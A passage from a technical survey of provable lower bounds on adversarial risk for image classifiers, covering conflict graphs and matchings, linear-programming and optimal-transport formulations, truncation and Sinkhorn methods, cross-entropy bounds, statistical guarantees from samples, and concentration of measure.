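Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound for classes 3 and 7 of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each class, so each distance matrix had four million entries. In place of steps 4 and 5, they used a standard assignment solver, which pairs off all the points so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart. If c of the k pairs are too far apart, then D_ε = c/k and the bound is ½(1 − c/k). The other k − c pairs form a maximum matching, and dividing their number by N = 2k gives the same value. Under the ℓ2 norm, the bound reached ½ at a much larger budget for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest.

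By the midpoint argument, every classifier fails on at least one end of each edge. Edges in a matching share no points, so a matching with m edges gives a lower bound of m failures for every classifier.

We can show that some classifier fails on only m points by using König's theorem about bipartite graphs, whose edges only run between two groups of points. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. König's theorem states that the smallest vertex cover has as many points as the largest matching has edges, which here is m. If we remove the points in a smallest cover, no edge joins any of the remaining points, so those of different classes lie more than 2ε apart and their ε-balls do not meet. A classifier can therefore give each remaining ball the label of the point at its centre and fail only on the m points in the cover. Bhagoji and colleagues remark that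 for finite spaces their transport theorem is essentially König's theorem.

### An example with eight points

Let class A consist of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class B of 1.8, 2.6, 6.9 and 10. With ε = 0.5, an edge joins two points of different classes that are at most 1 apart. The edges are 1–1.8, 2–1.8, 2–2.6 and 6–6.9. The edges 1–1.8, 2–2.6 and 6–6.9 share no points, so they form a matching. No matching can have four edges, because it would have to include all eight points, and 0 and 10 have no edges. Every classifier therefore fails on at least 3 of the 8 points, so its risk is at least 0.375.

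A classifier with a single threshold reaches this value. It answers A below 2 and B from 2 upwards, so it mislabels 1.8, 2 and 6 even without an attack. The adversary can move 1 only up to 1.5 and 2.6 only down to 2.1, so neither crosses the threshold, and the points 0, 6.9 and 10 are further from it. The three mislabelled points form a smallest vertex cover.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point makes no errors on the clean data. Under attack it fails on six of the eight points, all except 0 and 10, because each of those six lies within 0.5 of a place where the nearest label changes. Zero error on clean data is therefore not evidence that the bound is too high.

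The bound changes only when 2ε passes one of the distances in the matrix, so it rises in steps:

| Budget ε | Edges in the largest matching | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 2.45 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 2.45 and above | 4 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.3 the graph has two edges, but both share the point 2, so a classifier can resolve both conflicts by accepting an error at that point. Counting conflicts, or the points involved in them, can therefore greatly overstate the unavoidable error. If one mislabelled image of a 7 conflicts with fifty images of a 3, then 51 points have a conflict but only one error is unavoidable.

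### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the adversary may be able to move three or more points to the same location, which a list of pairs does not show. A set of points from different classes is called a conflict if some location lies within ε of all of them. A single point also counts as a conflict.

Consider a randomised classifier, which assigns each location a probability for every label and draws its answer from them. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Let q_i be the probability that the classifier labels point i correctly after the most damaging permitted change. If the adversary can move all the points of a conflict S to one location, the probabilities of their labels there add up to at most 1. The best possible accuracy is therefore at most the solution of a linear program:

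maximise (1/N) Σ q_i subject to q_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i in S} q_i ≤ 1 for every conflict S

Some classifier attains this value. At each location, it gives each class the largest q_i among that class's points within ε. The points with these largest values can all be perturbed to that location, so they form a conflict and their values add up to at most 1. The classifier can assign any remaining probability to an arbitrary label.

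Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the adversary's choices:

minimise Σ w(S) subject to Σ_{S containing i} w(S) = 1/N for every point i, with w(S) ≥ 0

The adversary splits each point's probability among the conflicts that contain it. For a conflict S, it moves an amount w(S) from each member to a common location, where no classifier can get more than w(S) right. Overall accuracy is then at most Σ w(S), so the risk is at least 1 − Σ w(S). This holds for any weights that satisfy the constraints, even if they are not optimal.

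Two groups found this result independently. Dai, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, used a conflict hypergraph, a generalisation of the conflict graph whose edges can join more than two points. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, worked with general distributions. For each non-empty set A of classes, they use a measure π_A to describe how much probability the adversary merges in groups with one input from each class in A. The members of each group must lie within ε of a common point, and the groups must together use up every class distribution exactly. The optimal risk is 1 minus the smallest possible total mass of the π_A. "Multimarginal" refers to coupling more than two distributions. With two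 classes, if the adversary merges probability m from each class with m from the other, the pairs have mass m and the single inputs have mass 1 − 2m. The total is 1 − m, so the risk is m, as in the matching calculation.

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also describes the problem without groups. After the attack, the best classifier picks the class with the most mass at each location. The adversary therefore tries to shift the classes so that the mass of the largest class at each location, summed over all locations, is as small as possible.

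### Three points that show the difference

If three points from three different classes form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 in the ℓ2 norm, the adversary can move any two of them to the same point, the midpoint of the side between them, once ε reaches 0.5. It can move all three to the same point only once ε reaches about 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

| Budget ε | Lowest risk, randomised classifiers | Lowest risk, deterministic classifiers |
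|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.577 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.577 and above | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When only pairs can merge, a randomised classifier can give each of the two relevant labels probability ½ at every midpoint, so it classifies each point correctly half the time. This is optimal because the adversary can put a weight of 1/6 on each of the three pairs, which uses all of each point's probability of 1/3 and gives a total weight of ½, equal to the classifier's error. A deterministic classifier can be correct under attack on only one of the three points, because any two conflict, so its error is 2/3. When all three points can merge, the q_i must add up to at most 1, and randomisation no longer helps.

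For two classes, randomisation never lowers the optimal risk, because the classifier built from König's theorem is deterministic. For three or more classes, the linear program gives the exact optimum for randomised classifiers but may give only a lower bound for deterministic ones. A network that always outputs its most probable label is deterministic, so part of the difference between its risk and the bound may be unavoidable. Computing the exact deterministic optimum means finding the largest set of points with no edges between them in the conflict graph, which is NP-hard for general graphs with three or more classes.

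A partial remedy is to add constraints that only deterministic classifiers have to satisfy. If every two points in a set are in conflict, a deterministic classifier is safe on at most one of them, even if no single location is within reach of them all. Adding the constraint Σ q_i ≤ 1 for such a set raises the bound in the first row of the table from ½ to 2/3. The higher bound does not hold for randomised classifiers.

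Whether points that conflict in pairs also conflict jointly depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and if every two boxes overlap, they all share a point. Pairwise distances are therefore enough to identify every ℓ∞ conflict. Under the ℓ2 norm, a set of points is a conflict if the smallest ball that contains it has a radius of at most ε, which takes longer to check in high dimensions.

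### Leaving out large conflicts

The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of classes. With ten classes of 100 points each, there are more than 10²⁰ sets with at most one point per class, and all of them are conflicts if the budget is large enough. One solution, called truncation, is to include only conflicts with at most L points.

A truncated program still gives a valid lower bound on error. Truncation leaves the adversary fewer ways to merge points, which removes constraints on the q_i, so the program may overstate the best accuracy but cannot understate it. In the three-point example with ε above 0.577, truncating to pairs gives a lower bound of ½ instead of 2/3.

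García Trillos and colleagues bound the loss from truncation. If the optimal attack merges a total mass of M_k in groups of k points, truncation at L lowers the bound by at most

Σ_{k > L} (k/L − 1) M_k.

The proof takes the weight on each large conflict and spreads it evenly over the conflict's subsets of size L. In the three-point example, the optimal attack puts a weight of 1/3 on the triple, so the formula allows a loss of (3/2 − 1) · 1/3 = 1/6, which is exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. Evaluating the formula requires solving the full problem, so an analyst can't use it directly to choose L, but it does show that truncation loses little when the optimal attack puts little weight on large conflicts.

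Truncation also caps the bound. Each unit of weight on a conflict accounts for at most L units of probability, so the weights must add up to at least 1/L and the bound can't exceed 1 − 1/L. This cap is 0.5 with pairs only and 0.667 when triples are included. For ten equally common classes, the true optimum can reach 0.9, so a truncated bound close to its cap may be far below the optimum.

The loss from truncation can fall as the budget grows. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with six points from three classes. Three of the points form an inner triangle with sides of length 1, and the other three form an outer triangle whose corners are each 2.02 from the corresponding inner corner. For budgets between 0.577 and 1.010, the best attack merges the three inner points, which gives a risk of 1/3, while using only pairs gives 1/4. For budgets between 1.010 and 1.073, the best attack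 pairs each inner point with an outer one, so using only pairs gives the exact risk of 1/2.

### Linear programming and Sinkhorn iterations

García Trillos and colleagues first list the conflicts. Every subset of a conflict is also a conflict, so their algorithm forms candidates of size k by combining conflicts of size k − 1 that differ in one point. It then checks whether a common location exists for each candidate. At small budgets, most combinations fail early and the list stays short. They then solve the adversary's linear program, which has one variable for each conflict and one constraint for each data point.

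Their alternative is a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method for approximate optimal transport. It adds an entropy term of strength η to the objective, which favours spreading the weight over many conflicts. The weight on each conflict then has a simple formula with one adjustable number per data point. The algorithm repeatedly picks the class whose constraints are most violated and adjusts that class's numbers to satisfy them. A final rounding step scales down any point with too much weight and assigns missing weight to single points. The constraints then hold exactly, so the result is a true lower bound. The researchers report that skipping the rounding hardly changes the computed risk, but without it the guarantee is only approximate.

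A smaller η brings the answer closer to the linear program's but slows the algorithm, and values below about 0.01 can make it numerically unstable. In a test with six synthetic classes, η = 0.1 already came close to the exact risk for conflicts of up to three points.

They tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten classes and 100 images per class, under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The worst-case operation counts for a problem of this size, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are:

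| Conflicts included | Linear program | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 100³⁰ | 100¹⁰ |
| Up to three points | 100⁹ | 100³ |

The linear program's worst-case run time grows with the cube of the number of possible conflicts, while Sinkhorn's grows roughly in proportion to that number. Actual run times depended mostly on the budget. At small budgets there were few conflicts, and both methods were practical. At larger budgets the number of conflicts grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the linear program after a time limit, while Sinkhorn could continue. Sinkhorn's values were always below the linear program's, but close to them with a suitable η.

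The bounds from pairs and from triples were almost identical as long as the risk was below 0.3. The researchers also compared them with the exact value on a smaller problem, with four classes and 50 images per class, where they could include every conflict. In almost all of these tests, pairs alone gave the exact value up to a risk of about 0.3. Above that, the values differed, especially under the ℓ∞ norm. This is plausible because ℓ∞ neighborhoods are boxes, so three points that conflict in pairs always conflict jointly, which is not always true under ℓ2.

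García Trillos and colleagues consider risks above 0.3 to be of little practical interest, since an unavoidable error of 20 per cent is already a reason to train with a smaller budget. This is reasonable if the analyst can choose the budget. If the application fixes the budget and the bound is high, the analyst needs to include larger conflicts.

### Searching for useful conflicts

Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, avoids truncation by searching for the few conflicts that an optimal attack needs. The adversary's linear program has N constraints, and a standard result on linear programs guarantees that some optimal solution has at most N non-zero weights, regardless of the number of classes. For 1,000 points in ten classes, the adversary can therefore attack optimally using at most 1,000 of the 10²⁰ possible conflicts.

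The search starts with the single points, which correspond to no attack and a bound of 0. It solves this small program, picks conflicts that received a positive weight, and alters them by adding a point from a new class or exchanging one point for another. It adds each altered set whose smallest enclosing ball has a radius of at most ε, then solves the program again. More conflicts can only raise the bound, and each intermediate bound is valid. But the search may stop short of the optimum, and an intermediate bound does not show how far it is from the optimum. The risk of an explicit classifier on the same points would give an upper limit. Penka notes that the solution of the dual program defines such a classifier, but leaves the comparison to future work.

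For a test with many overlapping classes, Penka drew 1,000 points from ten normal distributions in the plane. At the largest budget, 0.28, an exhaustive search found nearly 10 million conflicts. The genetic search ran for at most 300 seconds per budget and always came within 1 per cent of the exact risk.

A second test used 3,000 test images from the first 30 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, under the ℓ2 norm. At a budget of 5.4 the largest conflicts contained 11 images, and the exhaustive search took about 45 minutes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 8/255 can move an image an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74, about a third of this budget. The genetic search again came within 1 per cent of the exact value wherever Penka had one. He did not run the exhaustive search at larger budgets, and the genetic search did not converge there, so its bounds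 at those budgets are valid but may be too low. Truncation would be a poor substitute on this dataset, because with triples it could never give a bound above 0.667, while the optimal risk for 30 equal classes can reach 0.967.

Penka also studied an adversary that has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared distance of each move. The penalty shrinks as a parameter τ grows. Any set of points from different classes can then merge with some penalty, so the algorithm needs another way to decide which sets to add. It uses the dual solution, which assigns each point a value, and adds a set only if its members' values add up to more than the set's coefficient in the objective. It also deletes unused sets once the program holds more than three times as many sets as data points. On the synthetic data, the risk was at its maximum of 0.881 for τ of 5 and above, which is the error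 of a classifier that always predicts the largest class (119 of the 1,000 points). On the CIFAR-100 images, the algorithm converged in under 400 seconds for τ up to 7.

These risks are not lower bounds on R*_ε for any particular ε, because the penalised adversary can move a few points a long way if it leaves others in place. The program's optimal value is the risk minus the penalty, so Penka adds the penalty back before reporting the risk.

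### Cross-entropy and other losses

Most networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss −log v, where v is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The corresponding 0-1 loss is 1 − v, the chance of an error if the classifier draws its label from its own probabilities. Since −log v is at least 1 − v, a lower bound on the adversarial 0-1 loss is also a lower bound on the adversarial cross-entropy. It is usually too low for cross-entropy, because the two losses are equal only at v = 1. At v = ½ the 0-1 loss is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.693, and as v approaches 0 the cross-entropy grows without limit while the 0-1 loss stays below 1.

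The best classifier can also depend on the loss. Suppose one point of class B conflicts with each of three points of class A. To minimise the 0-1 loss, a classifier misclassifies the B point, for an average loss of 1/4. Its cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns the B point's correct label a probability of 0. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy assigns A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4 wherever they conflict. Its average loss is 0.562, more than twice the 0-1 bound.

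García Trillos and García Trillos derived the exact optimum for any loss that is convex in the predicted probabilities, provided some prediction has a finite loss for every label. For cross-entropy and an adversary with a fixed budget, their result keeps the constraints of the classifier's linear program and changes only the objective:

minimise −(1/N) Σ log q_i subject to Σ_{i in S} q_i ≤ 1 for every conflict S

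They also consider the family of losses (1 − v^(1−α))/(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1. The loss equals the 0-1 loss, 1 − v, at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy, −log v, as α approaches 1. It never decreases as α grows, so the exact lower bound for one α is also a valid lower bound for every larger α.

In the eight-point example at ε = 0.5, the optimal solution for cross-entropy sets q_i = ½ for the six points with a conflict and q_i = 1 for the points 0 and 10. The same values are optimal for the whole family:

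| Loss | Lowest possible adversarial loss |
|---|---|
| 0-1 (α = 0) | 0.375 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.477 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.520 |

A network with an adversarial cross-entropy of 0.6 on these points is 0.08 above the optimum, but comparing it with the 0-1 bound would suggest a gap of 0.225.

García Trillos and García Trillos compared the losses numerically on three synthetic classes with 20 points each. The lowest possible loss increased with both α and the budget. Once the adversary could merge all the classes completely, the best prediction was a probability of 1/3 for each label. This gives a loss of 0.667 for the 0-1 loss and log 3 = 1.099 for cross-entropy, so at large budgets the 0-1 bound is about 40 per cent below the lowest possible cross-entropy. The optimal classifiers for the two losses differed noticeably only near the boundaries between classes, where the cross-entropy classifier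 tended to give more weight to a point's own label.

They repeated the comparison on MNIST with 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, including conflicts of up to two or three images. The ordering by α was the same, and the choice between pairs and triples made little difference at small budgets. At large budgets truncation matters for cross-entropy as well, because the bound can't exceed log 2 = 0.693 with pairs or log 3 = 1.099 with triples, while four completely merged classes have a loss of log 4 = 1.386.

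Under the ℓ∞ norm, their solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large budgets. In such cases they suggest an intermediate loss such as α = 0.75, since its bound is valid for cross-entropy and higher than the 0-1 bound. Starting the solver from the solution for a smaller α also makes it much faster.

The objective value of an unfinished run may be too high to serve as a lower bound. The program for general losses minimises over classifiers, so any values of q_i that satisfy every constraint describe an actual classifier, whose loss is at or above the optimum. Many solvers also report a dual value, which is a valid lower bound if the dual solution satisfies its constraints. Penka's intermediate results are valid without this check because his program minimises over the adversary's weights.

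## Carrying the bound from a sample to the population

The sample optimum, V_n, is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach on n labelled points. Most analysts care more about R*_ε, the same quantity for the distribution that produced the points. If the points are independent draws from that distribution, subtracting a small correction from V_n gives a lower bound on R*_ε that holds with high probability. Determining how far R*_ε lies above V_n is much harder.

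### The one-sided guarantee

The lower bound has an elementary derivation. Take any classifier f fixed before the data arrive. Averaged over possible samples, its adversarial risk on the sample equals R_ε(f). On each sample, V_n is at most the risk of f, because V_n is the minimum over all classifiers. So E[V_n] ≤ R_ε(f) for every f, and therefore

E[V_n] ≤ R*_ε.

V_n also stays close to its mean. Replacing one example changes every classifier's risk on the sample by at most 1/n, so it changes the minimum by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other functions with this property, implies that V_n exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

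R*_ε ≥ V_n − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bhagoji and colleagues used 4,000 images for each dataset. With n = 4,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.019, so a sample optimum of 0.10 would mean that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.081 in the population. With the eight points of the earlier example, the correction is 0.433, which is more than the sample optimum of 0.375, so those points give no positive lower bound for the population.

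The examples must be independent, but they need not all follow the same distribution. An analyst can take equal numbers from each class, and the bound then applies to a population where the classes are equally common. Rotated or cropped copies of an image are not independent of the original, so they do not count towards n.

An analyst must also fix the budget and the classes in advance. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes, and an analyst who computes the bound for every pair and reports the highest should replace δ with δ/45. With 4,000 images per pair, this raises the correction from 0.019 to 0.029.

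When V_n is small, the exact binomial distribution gives a better bound. If each example is a random draw from the whole population, the number of sample points on which the optimal classifier fails is binomial with parameters n and R*_ε, and nV_n never exceeds this number. We can therefore treat nV_n as a count of failures and compute the usual lower confidence limit for a proportion. With 40 unavoidable failures among 4,000 points, the formula above gives a negative bound, while the binomial limit is about 0.0075.

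Any valid lower bound on V_n, such as one from a truncated linear program, can replace V_n in the formula. The derivation does not apply to cross-entropy, because that loss has no upper limit and a single example can change the average by more than 1/n.

### Why the guarantee needs no complexity term

The complexity term in a uniform convergence bound corrects for picking a classifier whose sample risk is too low by chance. In a lower bound on R*_ε, a sample value that is too low still leaves the bound valid, so the derivation only has to control the sample risk of one classifier, the one that is optimal for the population, which does not depend on the sample.

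The same argument works for any hypothesis class F, however large or complex. With probability at least 1 − δ, inf_F R_ε is at least the lowest adversarial risk of any member of F on the sample, minus the same correction.

Matching finds the exact minimum over all classifiers when there are two classes, but nobody has a general method for finding the minimum over neural networks of a given architecture. Training finds some network whose adversarial risk on the sample is at or above that minimum, so subtracting the correction from that risk does not give a lower bound. For example, the best network found in training may fail on 30 per cent of attacked training images when another network of the same architecture would fail on 5 per cent. The matching value is still a valid lower bound for the networks, but it may be far below their actual minimum.

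### Valid bounds of zero

The expected sample optimum can be well below R*_ε. In the running example, with normal classes centred at −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.5, R*_ε is 0.309. A sample with one point from each class has an optimum of ½ if the points are at most 1 apart and 0 otherwise. They are that close with probability 0.223, so the expected sample optimum is 0.111.

The expectation E[V_n] never falls as n grows. The risk of a classifier on n + 1 points is the average of its risks on the n + 1 subsets that leave out one point, and the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minimums. Two draws from continuous distributions almost never coincide, so at ε = 0, V_n is 0 at every sample size, even though the Bayes risk in the running example is 0.159.

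In high dimensions, a positive budget may make little difference. Suppose the inputs of both classes are uniform on a cube with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. The labels are then independent of the inputs, so every classifier has a risk of at least ½ even without an adversary. But a sample with 5,000 points per class contains 25 million pairs of points from different classes, and the expected number of pairs that an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 40/255 can move to the same point is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁰, so the sample optimum is almost certain to be 0.

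Pydi and Jog computed the sample optimum on real images, using classes 3 and 5 of CIFAR-10 (cats and dogs) and the same class numbers in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They drew 5,000 points per class from the last three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the optimum stayed at 0 up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the common budget of 8/255. Other pairs of classes gave very similar results.

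A sample optimum of 0 means that the conflict graph has no edges, so every cat image in the sample differs from every dog image by more than 80/255 in at least one colour value. Some classifier is therefore perfectly robust on these images, but this doesn't show that cats and dogs in general can be classified robustly. Pydi and Jog consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier for the true distributions against such a strong adversary.

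### Normal clouds around the data points

Pydi and Jog got bounds above zero by replacing each data point with a normal distribution centred on it, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The distributions of the two classes then overlap even if the points are far apart. They chose this approach because practitioners often add normal noise to training images.

They couple the two noised classes in two steps. They first pair the data points using an optimal coupling for the original sample, then apply the overlap coupling for normal distributions to each pair of clouds. If the centres of a pair are a distance D apart and ε is below D/2, the pair contributes Q((D/2 − ε)/σ), and the average over all pairs is a lower bound for the noised sample. When the original points have no conflicts, every pairing is optimal in the first step, so the bound depends on which pairing the solver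 returns. Choosing the pairing that maximises the final average would give a bound at least as high.

Pydi and Jog measured the noise level σ relative to σ*, half the mean distance between points of different classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the bound for CIFAR-10 was 0.25 with σ = σ* and 0 for the original images. They concluded that no algorithm can have an adversarial error below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 at this budget, even if it trains on images with this much added noise.

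That conclusion does not follow, because a lower bound depends on the distribution of the images under attack, and adding noise during training does not change the test images. The claim is also false for the original images, because the optimum of 0 at ε = 3 means that every cat in the sample is more than 6 away from every dog, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image makes no errors under attack.

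The bound of 0.25 applies to noised images, and it extends to the population of such images. Each original image still contributes between 0 and 1/n to the risk, so the one-sided guarantee applies. With 5,000 images per class, the correction is 0.012, which lowers the bound to 0.238 for cats and dogs with this noise added.

Few people would recognise such images. Since the mean distance exceeds 6, σ* exceeds 3, while the original colour values run from 0 to 1. Over 3,072 coordinates, the noise moves a typical image about 28 times the mean distance between a cat and a dog. Much of the bound also remains without an adversary. At ε = 0, a pair of clouds whose centres are the mean distance apart contributes Q(1) = 0.159.

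Giving the adversary a larger budget can turn a bound for noised images into one for clean images. If the noise never moved an image further than r, an adversary with a budget of ε + r could first add the noise and then attack, so the bound for noised images at ε would hold for clean images at ε + r. Normal noise has no strict limit, but at σ* its typical length is above 166, while no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart. The bound of 0.25 therefore gives no useful information about clean images. A smaller σ would make the noised distribution more realistic but would also lower the bound towards the original zero.

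### Jumps at a critical budget

V_n may not approach R*_ε, even with a lot of data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example. Three classes each have probability 1/3 and consist of a single point in the plane, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move each point by up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in the coordinates. It can move all three points to the origin, so the optimal risk is 2/3.

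If the third point moves to (−1 − 1/m, 0) for some whole number m, it lies 2 + 1/m from each of the others, and the adversary can no longer merge it with either. The adversary can still merge the first two, so the optimal risk is 1/3. This is true for every m, so the optimal risk stays at 1/3 as m grows, even though the distributions converge to one with an optimal risk of 2/3. The optimal classifiers do not converge to the optimal classifier for the limit either. At the origin, they give the third class a probability of 0, while the optimal classifier for the limit gives it 1/3.

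The sequence in this example consists of shifted distributions. Random samples would place every point exactly on one of the three original positions. For other distributions, however, random samples can fail in a similar way. Let one class be uniform on the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the other uniform on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 1), with the ℓ2 norm and a budget of 0.5. Each point can be paired with the point at the same height in the other class, exactly 1 away, so R*_ε is ½. In a random sample no two heights are equal, so all distances between the classes exceed 1 and V_n is 0 at every sample size. At a budget of 0.51, points whose heights differ by up to 0.2 can merge, and V_n approaches ½ as the sample grows.

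Failures of this kind occur only at budgets where R*_ε jumps. For any η > 0, a large enough random sample almost certainly has a pairing with the population in which all but a fraction η of the probability joins points of the same class at most η apart. An adversary with budget ε can move a sample point anywhere that an adversary with budget ε − η can move its partner. Every classifier's risk on the sample is therefore at least its population risk at the smaller budget, minus η, and so

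V_n ≥ R*_{ε−η} − η.

Together with the one-sided guarantee, this means that V_n converges to R*_ε unless R*_ε jumps as the budget rises to ε. Such jumps can occur at only countably many budgets, because R*_ε never decreases with the budget and stays between 0 and 1. If the two classes have densities, there are no such jumps at positive budgets, because the boundary of the set within reach has probability zero.

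An analyst can check for jumps by computing V_n at several nearby budgets. A sharp rise just above the chosen budget suggests that the reported value may be too low. Rounding can have the same effect as a small shift. Colour values in CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/255, so two images can differ by exactly 16/255, the limit for a conflict under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Comparing colour values as whole numbers instead of decimals avoids losing such conflicts.

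### Rates of convergence for an adversary that pays for distance

To know how many examples are enough, we need the rate at which the sample value of D_ε converges, which Pydi and Jog left open. Kim and Kwon prove rates, but for an adversary that is penalised for distance, like the one in Penka's experiments, and maximises the classifier's error minus the total penalty. The standard example of such a penalty is (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. The penalty must be continuous, strictly convex and symmetric, must eventually grow faster than the distance, and must meet a technical condition on its shape.

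These conditions exclude a fixed budget, which corresponds to a cost of 0 for changes up to size ε and infinity for larger ones. In more than one dimension, strict convexity also excludes costs based on the ℓ∞ distance, because that distance depends only on the largest coordinate difference.

The results are still relevant to R*_ε. With the cost (distance/ε)^p, moving a unit of probability farther than ε costs more than 1, which is more than the adversary can gain. The optimal value for an adversary charged this cost is therefore at most R*_ε. It is also at least R*_r − (r/ε)^p for any smaller budget r, since the adversary could use the best attack for that budget at a cost of at most (r/ε)^p. With p = 50 and r = 0.9ε, the subtracted term is about 0.005. For more than two classes, both bounds are for randomised classifiers.

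Using a cost instead of a fixed budget makes the problem smoother. Under a fixed budget, a classifier can be safe on one input and fail on another arbitrarily close to it. With a cost, the protected score of an input is the minimum, over all moves, of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after the move plus the cost of the move. Kim and Kwon show that the protected scores of two inputs differ by at most L_c times the distance between them, where L_c depends only on the cost.

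They use this to bound the generalisation error, by which they mean the difference in population risk between the classifier that is optimal for the sample and the one that is optimal for the population. It is at most 2 max(2, L_c) times W_1, the 1-Wasserstein distance between sample and population, with an added cost of 1 for changing a label. The same reasoning bounds the difference between the sample optimum and the population optimum by half this amount. If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected generalisation error shrinks at least as fast as the following rates, up to constants:

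| Input dimension | Rate | Factor by which n must grow to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) √log(1 + n) | slightly more than 4 |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 |
| 3,072 | n^(−1/3072) | about 10⁹²⁵ |

This gives no practical guarantee for CIFAR-10. The rates are upper bounds, so the actual error may fall faster. For data with bounded support, Kim and Kwon can replace the input dimension with any number above both 2 and the upper Wasserstein dimension, which is smaller than the input dimension if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. Even with an exponent of −1/20, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data. The constant also grows as the cost comes closer to enforcing a fixed budget. At distance ε the slope of the cost is p/ε, so with p = 50 and ε = 0.5, L_c is at least 100.

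### Confidence intervals and what they are centred on

Kim and Kwon also prove two central limit theorems for the penalized adversary. The first shows that the difference between the sample optimum and its expected value, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution whose variance is that of the optimal protected score. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 1/(2√n), or about 0.008 for 4,000 examples.

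An interval based on this theorem covers the expected sample optimum, which may be far below the population optimum, so a small standard error doesn't show that the sample is large enough. In the example with pure-noise labels, V_n is almost always 0 for a fixed budget, so it would barely vary between samples even though it is too low by ½.

The theorem also requires a unique optimal score. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal attack leaves some of the probability unmerged. If the attack merges all of it, we can add a constant to one class's scores and subtract it from the other's to get another optimal score, generally with a different variance.

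Their second theorem is centred on a population value, provided the same random noise is added to the sample and the population. The error again shrinks like 1/√n, with no dimension in the exponent. The noise density must have more derivatives than half the input dimension, as normal noise does, and the data must not have heavy tails. The resulting interval is for noised images, as with the clouds of Pydi and Jog, though the noise can be much weaker than σ*. The theorem gives no sample size at which the normal approximation becomes accurate. Matching points also no longer gives the exact optimum, because the noise turns each point into a continuous cloud.

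Both theorems allow every measurable classifier and use the 0-1 loss. Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and practical training losses to future work.

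## Bounding adversarial error from the concentration of the data

For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the sample optimum was 0 even at five times the common budget, yet trained classifiers mislabel many attacked images. Another kind of universal bound starts from the mistakes a classifier makes without an adversary. Suppose it mislabels 1 per cent of inputs. An adversary can change any input within ε of a mislabelled one into that mislabelled input. In some spaces, almost every input lies close to any region that holds 1 per cent of the probability, a property called concentration of measure.

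### The concentration function

Assume that every input x has one correct label c(x). The error region E of a classifier f is the set of inputs where f(x) ≠ c(x), and its probability μ(E) is the ordinary risk. The adversary can move an input into E exactly when the input lies in E ⊕ ε, the set of points within ε of E. The concentration function is the smallest probability this widened region can have if the ordinary risk is at least α:

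h(α, ε) = inf { μ(E ⊕ ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

Intrinsic robustness at level α is the highest robustness attainable by classifiers with an ordinary error of at least α. It equals 1 − h(α, ε) because every region is the error region of some classifier, one that is wrong inside the region and correct outside it. Since E ⊕ ε contains E, h(α, ε) is at least α.

For a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction and an ℓ2 budget, the regions that grow least are half-spaces, which consist of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Let Φ(z) = 1 − Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The boundary of a half-space with probability α lies at Φ⁻¹(α) along some direction, and widening moves it by ε, so

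h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε).

| Ordinary error α | h at ε = 1 | h at ε = 2 | h at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.260 | 0.639 | 0.912 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.372 | 0.750 |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.138 | 0.464 |

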